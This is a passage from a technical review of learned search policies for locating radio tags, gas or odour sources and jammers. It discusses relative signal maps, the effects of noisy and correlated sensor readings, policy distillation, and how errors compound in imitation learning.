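- The visibility map marks which cells the searcher has visited, so that the network can tell an unvisited cell from one with a weak signal.

The log-distance law shows what the subtraction achieves. If the tag is at distance d from some visited cell and at distance d₀ from the current one, the difference between their readings is

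(A − 10 n log₁₀ d) − (A − 10 n log₁₀ d₀) = 10 n log₁₀(d₀ / d)

A cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. A weaker battery, a different antenna or a tag under a thick coat lowers all readings by roughly the same amount, so the differences barely change. The exponent n affects the size of the differences but not their sign, which is positive where the visited cell is closer to the tag than the searcher is.

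A network could compute the variation map from the signal map, but training at a single site does little to encourage this, since absolute levels work just as well there. He and colleagues do the subtraction in advance, which makes it easier for training to settle on a rule that transfers. Centring the maps on the searcher similarly keeps the network from learning that the tag tends to be in a certain part of the training area.

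Differences between neighbouring cells are of little use, though. With Bonn's exponent, the signal strengthens by only 0.7 dB on average when a searcher 1 km from the tag moves 100 m closer. The scatter from buildings is more than ten times larger, and LoRaCompass works with signal levels 10 dB apart. Neighbouring cells share some obstacles, which reduces the scatter between them, but not enough to make a single step informative. Between 2 km and 1 km, the average gain is 4.8 dB in Bonn and 10.5 dB where the exponent is 3.5. A map with many cells over such a distance can show the trend despite the scatter.

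This fits what He and colleagues found when they varied the size of the maps. The success rate rose with map size and levelled off at ten cells in each direction, a square of 21 by 21 cells, or 2.1 km across. The best size probably depends on the site. Where hills rather than buildings block the signal, the irregularities are larger, so a wider map might be necessary.

Most of the map is empty for much of the search. After 20 moves, the searcher has visited at most 21 of the 441 cells, so the trend is hardest to see at the start. LoRaCompass's exploration bonus, which pushes the searcher towards less visited cells, helps fill the map.

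He and colleagues also tested the policy without some of its maps. They conclude that the variation map is critical for capturing the spatial pattern, that the visibility map is needed to show where readings exist, and that the signal map makes the policy robust to noise. All three contribute to the success rate. But the ablation doesn't show whether the variation map helps with new sites in particular or with searching in general. Testing this would require comparing how much each version's performance drops between its training site and the held-out ones.

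Keeping the signal map also has a drawback, because the map reintroduces absolute signal levels. The exploration bonus does too, because it shrinks as the reading approaches a reference level measured at the tag. A reference measured close to the tag transfers better than one measured far away, because sites differ less at short range. In the worked example, the two sites differ by 15 dB at 10 m and by 30 dB at 100 m. Still, some of LoRaCompass's small loss at new sites may come from the absolute levels it retains.

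### Directions from the wind and from antennas

In odour search, another way to make inputs and actions portable is to define them relative to the wind. The searcher that Piro and colleagues trained chooses between upwind, downwind and the two crosswind directions instead of north, east, south and west, and the program rotates these directions to fit its current wind estimate. A policy trained in a west wind therefore needs no change when the wind comes from the north.

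The searcher updates its wind estimate Ū at every step from the local wind u:

Ū(new) = (1 − α) · Ū(old) + α · u, with α = 1 − e^(−1/τ)

where τ is the wind memory in steps. With τ = 1, the latest measurement has a weight of 63%, and with τ = 100 it has a weight of 1%. Because the only other input is the time since the last detection, the whole policy fits in a table of 500 times by four actions.

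This simple policy reached the source in about 90% of searches in mild wind, compared with 50 to 70% for cast-and-surge. Both used the same wind estimate, so the difference comes from the learned sequence of moves after losing the odour, not from the wind-relative directions. Wind-relative actions mean a policy can be used at a new site, but they don't guarantee that it will work well there, as Piro and colleagues found when they moved policies from strong wind to mild.

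The searcher here also depends on one absolute level, because it registers a detection when the concentration exceeds a fixed threshold, about six times the average. A weaker source would exceed the threshold less often, so the same time since the last detection would mean something different.

A radio searcher has no wind to use, but with several antennas it can get directional information from the signal. A wave arriving at an angle θ reaches one antenna slightly before the next, which produces a phase difference of 2π · s · sin θ / λ, where s is the antenna spacing and λ the wavelength. For the satellite-navigation frequency that Khan and colleagues simulate, λ is 19 cm. If the antennas are half a wavelength apart, a wave from 30° to the side gives a phase difference of 90°. The phase difference doesn't depend on transmit power, so a jammer twice as strong gives the same value.

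Khan and colleagues trained each policy on one type of input: the mean of the raw signal, its standard deviation, its root mean square (a measure of strength), or the phase differences between antennas. Phase differences gave the most stable training and the most accurate localisation. The other three varied little across the hall except near its centre, while the phase differences stayed distinct from cell to cell.

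That explanation is a reason to be cautious about transfer. If the phase pattern is distinct in every cell, a policy can use it as a fingerprint to recognise places in the training hall, which would be useless in another building. Fingerprints are even easier to use here because the network receives the signal features of the goal as well as those of its current position. A searcher looking for an unknown jammer wouldn't have the goal's features. Khan and colleagues report that meta-learning gave positive transfer to unseen environments, but they give no success rate. The study is good evidence that phase differences are informative within one simulated hall, but only weak evidence that they would be in others.

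Their preprocessing also reflects a common misunderstanding that standardizing inputs removes differences in signal level between sites. They subtract the training mean from each input and divide by the training standard deviation, both in training and in testing. This helps the network train, but if all readings at a new site are 20 dB lower, that difference remains after rescaling, expressed in training standard deviations. The variation map removes it by subtracting a reading taken during the current search.

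### Where the regularities fail

An input works at a new site only if the physical regularity behind it also holds there. He et al. argue that "closer is stronger" holds at any site because a signal always loses energy as it travels. But the signal's path can be longer than the straight-line distance to the tag, and the path-loss exponent n can differ between directions within one site. For example, a hilltop might be 1.5 km from the tag with a clear view of it (n = 2), while a street is 100 m from the tag but behind large buildings (n = 3.5). In the worked example, the signal strength is about −104 dBm on the hilltop and −110 dBm on the street. A searcher that follows the stronger reading would go to the hilltop, even though the street is much closer to the tag.

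Reflections cause similar errors on a smaller scale, since a wall facing the tag can produce a spot of strong signal well away from the tag. A wide map helps when these spots are small enough for the surrounding cells to outweigh them. It helps much less when a ridge or river valley distorts the signal over a kilometre or more. The broad pattern was visible in the signal maps of all five test sites, but these were urban and suburban. The pattern is most likely to break in mountains, where a lost hiker might be wearing such a tag.

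Antenna phases are more sensitive to reflections than signal strength is. The formula for the phase difference assumes that one wave arrives from one direction. In the metal-walled hall of Khan and colleagues, each antenna receives the sum of many reflected waves, so the resulting phase may not indicate the jammer's direction and can change when a shelf moves. On open ground, where the assumption holds, phase differences would probably transfer much better than indoors. The simulated receiver also keeps a fixed orientation, so a robot that turned would need to correct for its heading, as the odour searcher corrects for the wind.

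When there are several sources, a stronger signal may also fail to indicate a closer source. Suppose a searcher with a radiation detector is 10 m from a weak source and 50 m from one that is a hundred times stronger. By the inverse-square law, the distant source supplies four-fifths of the counts. A searcher following relative readings would pass the weak source, and after finding the strong one it would keep returning there. Radio tags can avoid this by broadcasting an identifier, but gas and radiation have none. A search for several such sources therefore needs a model that can subtract the sources already found, not just a map of differences between readings.

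Relative inputs also need a signal to compare. LoRaCompass records a lost signal as −120 dBm. When the search starts more than 2 km from the tag, most visited cells may contain this value, so the variation map is close to zero everywhere and doesn't indicate which way to go. Lost signals also distort cell averages closer to the tag. A cell with one reading of −80 dBm and one lost broadcast averages −100 dBm, the same as a cell where the signal is actually that weak. In a field trial on foot, more than 10% of broadcasts were lost, though the searcher still reached the tag's vicinity.

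The distance at which a tag's signal is lost also depends on the tag's settings. LoRa devices can trade speed for range, and the thresholds that Vargas Villar and colleagues list for decoding a packet differ by 12.5 dB between a fast setting and the slowest one. Where the path-loss exponent n is 2, this changes the range by a factor of about four. A policy that has learned roughly how far away the signal is lost would be wrong after a change of setting, even at its training site.

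For odour, the corresponding test is air without a steady wind. Piro and colleagues trained separate policies for this case, so unfamiliar conditions can't explain their failures. The policies did best with a wind memory of about 3 to 7 steps, and with the longest memories they did worse than a spiral that restarts at each detection. In a steady wind, a long average shows where the odour comes from. Without a steady wind, it combines unrelated gusts, and the searcher commits to an arbitrary direction. A short memory still works because each gust keeps its direction for a few steps. Wind memory is therefore useful in both kinds of air, but only if the averaging time suits the flow.

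### What these inputs require

The designer has to know the relevant physics to choose any of these inputs, for example, that a constant offset cancels in a difference of decibel readings, or that odour travels with the wind. Some inputs also need extra hardware. A signal map needs only an ordinary receiver and GPS, but an odour searcher needs a wind sensor, and measuring phase differences requires several synchronised antennas.

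In the radio case, the policy also needs data from one site. The five sites in He et al. average about 69,000 readings each, or roughly 43 per 100 m cell. Rademacher et al. estimate that reliably fitting the log-distance law alone takes more than 20,000 readings. Collecting the site data takes a substantial survey, but it doesn't require a physical model of the town or any control over its buildings and weather.

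He and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by using the fixed LoRa gateways that many cities already have. Bus drivers or postal workers could carry tags past them. The gateway would stand in for the lost tag, and the moving tag for the searcher. Swapping these roles is sound in principle because path loss is the same in both directions. But gateways are usually on roofs or poles, while a missing person's tag is near the ground, often behind something. A policy trained on such data would therefore face a domain shift in its first real search, even in the city where the data was collected.

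## What do noisy sensor readings do to a search?

Noise can hide which of two neighbouring cells is closer to the source. Suppose the average signal is 1 dB stronger in the closer cell, and single readings scatter around each cell's average with a standard deviation of 6 dB. A searcher takes one reading in each cell and moves to the cell with the stronger reading. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the closer cell's reading minus the other cell's has a mean of 1 dB and a standard deviation of √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 dB. The searcher chooses correctly when this difference is positive, which happens with probability Φ(1/8.5) ≈ 0.55, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, compared with 0.5 for a random guess.

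Averaging n readings in each cell divides the standard deviation of the difference by √n. For a true gap Δ and a noise level σ, the chance of choosing correctly is then

Φ( (Δ / σ) · √(n / 2) )

For a probability of 90%, the expression inside Φ must equal 1.28, so n = 2 · (1.28 · σ / Δ)². With a gap of 1 dB and noise of 6 dB, n is about 118 readings per cell. At one reading every two minutes, comparing two cells would take almost eight hours.

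| True gap between the cells | Correct choices with one reading per cell | Readings per cell needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dB | 55% | 118 |
| 2 dB | 59% | 30 |
| 5 dB | 72% | 5 |
| 10 dB | 88% | 2 |

The number of readings needed falls with the square of the gap, so a searcher gains much more from comparing cells that are far apart than from waiting in one place. This is a second reason for LoRaCompass's wide maps, and it would apply even at the training site.

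Noise of 6 dB is realistic. *Rigidity-Based Multi-UAV Trajectory Optimization for Rapid Cooperative Emergency Target Localization* (Lee and Seo, 2026) plans flight paths for drones that locate an emergency caller's phone, and cites International Telecommunication Union values of 3 to 6 dB for places with a clear line of sight. Some earlier studies of similar tasks assumed 0.01 dB. With so little noise, one reading per cell would almost always identify the stronger of two signals that differ by 1 dB, so good results under that assumption are weak evidence of how a search would perform with a real receiver.

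However, much of the variation behind these standard values comes from buildings and trees, so averaging readings at one spot doesn't remove it. *Deep Learning-Assisted UAV Localization Framework for Post-Disaster Search and Rescue Missions* (2026) therefore models a blocked signal with both a random error and a fixed loss that depends on the obstacle. In heavily obstructed disaster areas, the fixed loss often adds more error to the estimated position than the random error does.

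### Exaggerated differences and policy distillation

Noise also makes cells look more different than they are. In the example with a true gap of 1 dB, the average size of the gap between two single readings, ignoring its sign, is 6.8 dB. If the true gap is 10 dB, the average apparent gap is 11 dB. Noise therefore exaggerates the small difference almost sevenfold and the large one by only a tenth. He and colleagues give the general inequality:

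E|v(p) − v(q)| > |E v(p) − E v(q)|

Here v(p) and v(q) are the readings in cells p and q. The left side is the average apparent gap, and the right side is the true gap. Random errors cancel in an average of signed differences but not in an average of their sizes, which can't be negative.

A policy that responds to these differences may follow what looks like a steep slope where the signal is almost flat. LoRaCompass's variation map is especially vulnerable because every value in it depends on the signal in the searcher's current cell. If the only reading in that cell is 10 dB too high, all the other cells appear 10 dB too weak, and the searcher seems to be at a signal peak. More readings in the same cell would correct the error, but they take time.

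He and colleagues try to reduce the need for repeat visits through policy distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. They train two agents in parallel: a student that receives noisy readings, and a teacher that receives noise-free ones. The first part of each network converts the maps into a list of numbers, the search feature, and the second part uses this list to choose a move. The distillation loss penalises the student when its feature zₖ at step k differs from the teacher's feature z′ₖ:

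L_PD = Σ MSE(zₖ, z′ₖ)

The sum runs over the steps of a search, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two lists. Training minimises 1.5 times this loss plus the policy-gradient loss and a third term, which speeds up training by making the feature predict good moves.

Distillation can't supply information missing from the readings, but it can teach the student to combine readings from many cells. With only one reading from each of two cells 1 dB apart, no network can pick the stronger one more than 55% of the time. Suppose instead that the student has one reading from each of ten cells to the east and ten to the west, and the eastern cells are 5 dB stronger on average. Comparing the two averages gives the right direction 97% of the time, versus 72% for comparing one cell on each side. The teacher's feature comes from the noise-free pattern, so training the student to match it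 favors pooling readings in this way.

He and colleagues measured the benefit of distillation in efficiency, which is the length of the shortest path divided by the number of moves taken, averaged over successful searches. Efficiency rose with the weight on the distillation loss, but they plot the gain without stating its size in the text. Because the measure excludes failed searches, it doesn't show whether distillation helps the searcher find more tags. A greedy version of their policy often got stuck but still had high efficiency, because only its few successes counted.

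The method needs a simulator that can remove the noise, which in practice means averaging many recorded readings. He and colleagues' sites have about 43 readings per cell. With a scatter of 6 dB, their average is still off by about 0.9 dB, nearly as much as the gap between the neighbouring cells in the example. The teacher's map therefore still has some noise, though much less than the student's.

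### When successive readings share an error

The calculations so far assume that every reading has a new, independent error. But a lorry parked beside the receiver can weaken ten broadcasts in a row, and a patch of odour that covers a sensor now will probably still cover it a moment later. Averaging then helps less. If the correlation between successive readings is r, and it falls to r², r³ and so on for readings further apart, the variance of a long average is larger than with independent readings by a factor of

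1 + 2 · (r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r) / (1 − r)

This factor is 3 for r = 0.5 and 19 for r = 0.9. With r = 0.9, the 118 readings per cell become about 2,250.

Correlation between readings does more damage if the searcher ignores it. Suppose a detection is four times as likely if the source is in cell A as if it is in cell B, and one patch of odour causes ten detections in a row. A searcher that treats the detections as independent multiplies the odds of A over B by 4¹⁰, or about a million. If the first detection made the other nine certain, the correct factor is 4.

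*Exploring Bayesian olfactory search in realistic turbulent flows* (Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this mistake matters. It simulates turbulent air carrying particles from a source, with either no mean wind or a mean wind of 1.2, 2.5, 4.9 or 7.4 times the typical turbulent fluctuation. The searcher moves through a flat grid of about 3,250 cells. At each step it registers whether the number of particles in its cell exceeds a threshold, updates its belief about the source's location and moves to a neighbouring cell. It fails if it doesn't reach the source within 2,500 steps.

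Heinonen and colleagues gave the searcher the true probability of a detection at every position, measured from the same simulation. The searcher's model is therefore wrong only in treating successive readings as independent. This setup isolates the effect of correlation better than a field trial could.

For a searcher that stays in one place, they derived an upper bound on the time T needed to estimate the source's position:

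T ≤ (A / ν) · max{ 1/2, (1 + r) / (1 − r) }

Here ν is the number of readings per unit of time, A depends on the required precision, and r is the probability of a detection right after another detection minus the probability of a detection right after a miss. At r = 0.9, the bound is 19 times as large as for independent readings, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1. Negative correlation lowers it by at most half. Even after this time, a stationary searcher can only narrow the source's location to a curve of positions with the same detection rate, so it has to move to find out where on the curve the source is.

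Moving reduces the correlation between a searcher's readings, by an amount that depends on its direction. When the searcher moves downwind, it travels with the odour and keeps meeting the same patch. Heinonen and colleagues averaged the bound over the searcher's positions and moves to estimate its arrival time. The estimate followed the general trend but was too pessimistic in almost every case.

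### Which search rules tolerate correlated readings

Heinonen and colleagues compared a near-optimal policy with a family of infotaxis-type rules, ranging from pure infotaxis to a greedy rule that heads for the source's expected position. They computed the near-optimal policy with the Sarsop solver rather than reinforcement learning, assuming independent readings. To vary the correlation between readings without changing the detection probabilities, they ran the plume at different speeds relative to the searcher, from frozen to twice the standard speed. In a final condition, they drew the readings independently.

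In strong mean wind, the near-optimal policy usually reached the source sooner than every rule in the family, even though its model was wrong. The exceptions were when the plume changed slowly and correlations were strong. The comparison favored the rules, because the experimenters chose the best one separately for each condition, which a searcher at a new site couldn't do.

Without a mean wind, the result reversed, and the infotaxis family won by a considerable margin at all five plume speeds. Pure infotaxis was the best member of the family at three of them. Correlations are strongest in this case because no wind carries the patches past the searcher, so the belief is least reliable. This hurts the performance of a policy that commits to the most likely location more than that of one that keeps gathering information. In Loisy and Heinonen's benchmark, which used independent readings, the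 learned policy had won without wind, so a method's ranking under independent noise may not hold in real air.

Correlation sometimes helps the searcher. In strong wind, at moderate plume speeds, it reached the source sooner than with independent readings. The benefit disappeared when Heinonen and colleagues kept only the correlation between one reading and the next, which suggests it comes from the plume's larger structure. In the real plume, the second detection was more likely to be near the centreline, so the searcher spent less time far to the side or upwind of the source, where detections are rare.

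They also computed a policy that accounts for the correlation. Its belief update uses the probability of the new reading given the previous reading and the last move. This typically reduced the excess arrival time (the time beyond that of a direct path) by 5 to 15%. In a few cases the policy did worse than the original, probably because the larger planning problem is harder to solve in the same computing time. Without wind, it still did worse than the infotaxis family. Accounting for the correlation in the infotaxis-type rule, which looks only one step ahead, made that rule markedly worse, though preliminary tests suggest that planning two or more steps ahead would help.

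### Measuring too often

When sensor noise is correlated over time, taking readings more often soon brings little further gain. Suppose the correlation between two readings t seconds apart is e^(−t/10). The time in the bound is 21.6 · A seconds for a searcher that takes one reading every 10 seconds, and 20.0 · A seconds for one that takes a reading every second. Taking readings ten times as often therefore shortens the time by only about 7.5%.

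Heinonen and colleagues simulated searches with the searcher's speed fixed and varied the number of readings per move, running 10,000 searches for each setting. Performance was best at about one reading per move. With more, the failure rate rose strongly, because many nearly identical readings made the searcher's belief sharply peaked in the wrong place. The searcher then sometimes went to a region with almost no odour and got trapped there. When they drew the readings independently, more readings always helped.

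The harm comes from wrongly assuming that the readings are independent, so a searcher can avoid it by discarding the extra readings or giving them less weight. Engineers should check how quickly readings become independent before they raise a sensor's sampling rate.

A higher detection threshold makes the searcher wait longer for the first detection, but that detection usually happens closer to the source, so the search that follows is shorter. In weak wind, raising the threshold eightfold would roughly halve the search time and quadruple the wait. The best threshold is lower in a larger search area.

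### Noise that differs between training and use

Learned policies can face the same problem, because their simulators often simplify the noise. For example, LoRaCompass's simulator draws each reading separately, so the errors in successive readings are independent. In a town, the errors may be correlated, and a few field searches can't show how much correlation the policy tolerates.

Training with realistic noise can make learning harder. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) found that agents trained without noise sometimes did better in noisy games than agents trained in those same games. The name comes from the idea that a tennis player might learn the basics better indoors, away from the wind.

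Researchers built small grid versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, with 60 variants in total. To make a noisy variant, they added random numbers to the game's table of transition probabilities, then rescaled the table so that each set of probabilities summed to one. The random numbers had a standard deviation of 0.1 in the low-noise setting and 0.5 in the high-noise setting. With this noise, the game can occasionally jump to a state that its rules would normally forbid. The researchers trained 500 agents for 1,000 games under each condition. In several variants, agents trained in the clean game earned more reward in the noisy game than agents trained in the noisy game itself. The effect appeared with two learning algorithms and two exploration methods, and also when the change to the game was more meaningful, such as ghosts that could teleport.

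This means that noise got in the way of learning. By definition, no strategy learned in the clean game can beat the best strategy for the noisy game when both are played with noise, so the players trained with noise must have failed to find that best strategy.

Noise in a robot's observations similarly reduced performance in an experiment on fitting cylindrical parts together. *Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances* (2026) reports success rates at different stages of training, apparently with the noise present throughout. The noise level is the standard deviation of the error added to each observation.

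| Noise level | Success in attempts 1–400 | Success in attempts 1,601–2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.8% | 98.7% |
| 0.02 | 38.5% | 97.4% |
| 0.05 | 19.7% | 86.7% |
| 0.1 | 15.6% | 62.0% |
| 0.2 | 9.9% | 32.8% |

Light noise mainly slowed learning, and more training recovered nearly all of the lost performance. With heavy noise, success was still low at the end of training and had almost stopped improving. More training is a reasonable response to light noise, but it can't replace information missing from the readings.

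Whether clean training helped in the games depended on what the players had explored. Both groups had mostly tried the same actions in the same states when the clean-trained players won, but their experience differed more when the clean-trained players lost. Bono and colleagues report modest correlations, 0.43 in PacMan and 0.26 in Pong, between this difference in experience and the clean-trained players' lead. Their explanation requires these correlations to be negative, so they may have subtracted the rewards in the opposite order from the one they describe.

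These results only weakly support training a search policy without sensor noise. The noise in the games changes what happens next, but the players always see the exact state. Most of the players also used lookup tables rather than neural networks, although a smaller test with DQN in PacMan gave consistent results.

The explanation based on experience suggests that training without noise would be risky for a search. In noise-free training, comparing single readings from two cells always picks the stronger cell, even if they differ by only 1 dB, so the policy isn't rewarded for pooling readings or checking a surprising one. In use, the same comparison would be right 55% of the time, and the wrong moves would lead to histories that never came up in training. Distillation looks like a sensible compromise, since the student trains on noisy readings while the teacher provides a clean target.

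### Tests at more than one noise level

The most direct test would freeze one search policy after training and then raise the random noise in its readings step by step. Two studies from 2026 come close. *CIG-RL* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of locating a gas leak in a simulated 60 by 60 m area at two noise levels. The higher level had a quarter more noise from the wind and a relative sensor error of 40% instead of 25%. The study trained and tested each learned policy at the same noise level, so the results show how much harder the task became, not what happens when the noise changes after training.

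Sensor noise lowered the success rates of all eight methods. Infotaxis fell from 87.6% to 83.0%, and CIG-RL, Lee and colleagues' method, fell from 98.3% to 95.0%. During training, CIG-RL gets an extra reward for reaching situations where the change in its belief is hard to predict, so it practises with misleading readings. AID-RL, an earlier learned method that heads for places with high readings, fell the most, from 73.9% to 63.4%. Lee and colleagues had expected this weakness, because noise can produce a high reading far from the source. With 1,000 searches per setting, chance could move each score by a point or two, so only the larger differences between these falls are informative.

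Every method in this comparison also knew the correct noise level and used it to update its belief. A searcher that assumed too little noise would trust each reading too much, as in the example with ten detections from one patch. The results therefore probably understate the loss at a site with unexpected noise.

Lee and Seo trained their policies with PPO at a noise level of 5 dB. They then tested them, without retraining, with errors added to the drones' own positions or an extra signal loss of 1 to 5 dB. Under severe disturbances, the learned policies degraded more than a hand-designed planner, which needs no training and moves the drones to where their distances to the phone best determine its location. The experiment tests fixed policies, but the extra loss is a systematic shift rather than random noise. Neither study covers the most harmful possible corruption of readings, which worst-case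 training is meant to handle.

Lee and Seo's planner also shows how noise can mislead a hand-written method. The usual approach chooses the moves that would give the most information if the current estimate of the phone's position were right. Early in a search, that estimate can be far off, so the drones collect readings that only help refine a wrong estimate. The new planner uses the same estimate but puts more weight on spreading the drones out, and it cut search time by 32.9% in simulation.

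### Slow and drifting sensors

Many gas sensors also introduce errors because they react slowly. *Probabilistic Multi-Robot Gas Source Localization with Uncalibrated Sensors* (2026) models a metal-oxide sensor, a common type whose electrical resistance changes with the gas around it, as a first-order system. By t seconds after a sudden change in concentration, such a sensor has registered a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the change, where τ is its response time. If τ is 5 seconds, a robot moving at 0.27 m/s, the top speed in that study, would record a steadily rising concentration about 1.35 m too late. It could pass through a narrow patch of gas before the sensor registered most of the change in concentration.

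Lag also makes successive readings similar. If the concentration fluctuates at random from one second to the next, a sensor with τ = 5 seconds that takes one reading per second produces successive readings with a correlation of about 0.82. A searcher that treated these readings as independent would count about ten times as much evidence as it has, by the formula for correlated averages.

The simplest remedy is to wait before each measurement. In real trials with a carbon dioxide leak in a gym, Lee and colleagues' robot paused for 5 seconds at each position before measuring. A pause of that length would capture 92% of a change if τ = 2 seconds, but only 39% if τ = 10 seconds. Waiting also makes every unnecessary move take longer. In the harder of two layouts, infotaxis needed about 61 moves and CIG-RL about 31, so the pauses alone took roughly 5 minutes and 2.5 minutes, respectively.

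The choice of sensor matters too. France and Daescu (2025), in *Olfactory Inertial Odometry*, tested a robot arm that follows an odour to its source over a short distance. Using reinforcement learning, the arm averaged 32.8 seconds with electrochemical sensors and 21.0 seconds with metal-oxide ones. The two types differ in more than response speed, so lag may not explain the whole gap. The metal-oxide sensors also took about an hour to warm up, while the electrochemical ones took one or two minutes, and in an emergency that delay would far outweigh the 12 seconds saved.

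Drift is a slow change in a sensor's output while the gas stays the same. Few published numbers show how it affects searches. France and Daescu checked that their noise model held for up to 30 minutes of use, but warn that these sensors are known to drift in longer runs. Their robot follows the change from one reading to the next, which removes most of a slow drift. But when a map is used to compare the current cell with one visited an hour ago, the difference between the two readings includes an hour of drift.

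Replacing a sensor can have an effect similar to drift, since the baseline resistance of metal-oxide sensors varies from one unit to another. Subtracting readings doesn't fully correct for this, because the output isn't proportional to the concentration. A policy trained with one sensor may therefore need recalibrated inputs before it can use another, even at the same site. During a long search, the robot can return to a cell it has already measured. If the gas there is steady, the difference between the old and new averages estimates the drift, though the detour takes time.

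## How do single wrong moves add up over a long search?

A searcher that gets closer to the source on 70% of its moves arrives quickly. At 55% it takes about four times as long, and below 50% it will probably never arrive. A walk on a line shows why. Suppose the source is d cells away, and each move takes the searcher one cell towards it with probability p and one cell away with probability 1 − p, whatever happened before. The average progress per move is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 cells, so the average number of moves needed to cover the distance is

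d / (2p − 1)

The table uses d = 20, which is a tag 2 km away on the 100 m grid, and the tag search's limit of 500 moves.

| Chance p that a move is right | Average moves to the source | Chance of arriving within 500 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 50 | almost 100% |
| 0.55 | 200 | 96% |
| 0.52 | 500 | 68% |
| 0.50 | no finite average | 37% |
| 0.45 | usually never arrives | 2% |

At p = 0.50 the searcher does reach the source eventually, but some searches last so long that the average is infinite.

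The same loss of accuracy lengthens the search far more when p is close to one half. A fall from 0.70 to 0.67 adds about 9 moves to the average, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.52 adds 300. A searcher that compares single noisy readings from neighbouring cells may be right only 55% of the time, so even a small further drop in accuracy can make its search hopelessly long.

### What a small change in the readings can do

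The walk takes p as given. Another simple model starts from the readings and can be used to calculate how much a fixed policy's success rate can change when the site changes slightly. It compares two sites by total variation, the largest difference between them in the probability of any set of readings. Suppose this difference is at most e at every step, given the same history.

Now imagine two copies of the policy, one at each site, starting at the same offset from the source. For any two distributions that differ by at most e, one can draw a pair of readings that are equal with probability at least 1 − e, while each still has the right distribution for its own site. Mathematicians call this a coupling. As long as the readings have been equal, the two searchers have the same history, so they make the same move and stay in matching positions. All T readings agree with probability at least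 (1 − e)^T, and both searches then end in the same way. The success rates at the two sites therefore differ by at most

1 − (1 − e)^T

With e = 0.01, the bound is 0.63 over 100 moves and 0.99 over 500. The bound therefore allows a policy that always succeeds at its training site to succeed in only 1% of 500-move searches at the new one. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 percentage points over 500 moves, e would have to be about 0.0002.

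Real sites differ by much more than that. If readings scatter by 6 dB and the average level shifts by only 1 dB, e is about 0.07. Yet a uniform shift of 1 dB would hardly affect a policy that uses differences between cells. The bound counts the first unequal reading as a total loss, although most unequal readings don't change the move and most changed moves don't make the search fail.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use a similar argument for a policy that runs in two environments with slightly different dynamics. They give an example that reaches their bound on the loss of reward, which proves that the bound can't be improved. In one environment, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever, while in the other it has a small chance at each step of entering a worthless state with no exit. The worst case therefore requires an irreversible mistake.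 In a search, a final decision to stop in the wrong place could be such a mistake, but a single step west instead of east would not be.

### Errors that grow with the square of the horizon

Researchers in imitation learning have studied the difference between these two kinds of mistake in the most detail. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a learner trains on recorded demonstrations to predict what an expert would do in each situation. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the learner's errors can compound, because its own moves determine which situations it meets next.

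Suppose the learner picks a wrong move once in 10,000 situations of the kind the expert visits, and a task lasts 500 moves. About 5% of runs then contain a mistake. If a mistake leads to unfamiliar situations where the learner gets every later move wrong, it ruins 250 moves on average, so the average over all runs is about 12.5 bad moves. With 1,000 moves per run, about twice as many runs contain a mistake and each mistake ruins twice as many moves, so the average is about four times as large. In general, with T moves, an error rate of ε and a loss of at most 1 per move, the extra loss can reach the order of T²ε.

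Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the condition for slower growth. Let u be the most that one wrong move can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most

u · T · ε

If a mistake adds two moves, one in the wrong direction and one back, the example gives 0.1 extra moves per run of 500 and 0.2 per run of 1,000. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u is as large as T and the growth is quadratic again.

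In this formula, however, ε means something different: the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. A small u means that an expert could recover from a mistake, but the learner also has to know how. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, trains it to do so. DAgger runs the current policy, asks the expert for the right move in every situation the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data, and trains again.

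### When the quadratic growth disappears

The quadratic result holds for a given error rate per move, but longer demonstrations also give the learner more data. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this can cancel the extra growth. They measure the share of runs in which the learner would depart from the expert at least once, instead of the error rate per move. With n demonstrations, this share falls in proportion to 1/n, whatever the length of the run. If a run either succeeds or fails, the loss then doesn't depend on the run's length, and if every move adds to the loss, the total grows only linearly with length.

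Avoiding quadratic growth in the gap between learner and expert requires a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the expert's move. The expert must also always make the same move in the same situation, the learner's policy class must contain the expert's policy, and the learner must use the same network at every step. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap didn't grow with the horizon. The growth is still quadratic when the learner uses a separate policy for each step and every move is scored.

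These conditions can easily fail. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when a learner can't represent the expert exactly, training it with any loss that sums errors over steps can multiply the smallest achievable error by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the horizon. The data contain enough information to avoid this, but extracting it can take an impractical amount of computation.

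In a search, the mismatch between what the expert and the learner know is extreme if the expert knows where the source is. The expert walks straight there, and a learner that sees only the readings can't copy it. The demonstrations also contain no examples of looking for the source, since the expert never needs to. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) tested a milder mismatch with simulated walking figures, where the expert saw the full state and the learner saw only the three latest observations. As the horizon increased from 50 to 450 steps, the learner's loss grew strongly under behaviour cloning and less under DAgger.

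Mistakes in the demonstrations also make the horizon matter again. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, assume that the expert makes a random move with probability η, and that the learner should match what the expert would do without those mistakes. If the learner has only recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), where H is the horizon. With η = 0.05, that factor is about 190 for 100 moves and more than 10¹¹ for 500. If the learner can query the same unreliable expert about situations it reaches itself, the number grows at most with the square of the horizon.

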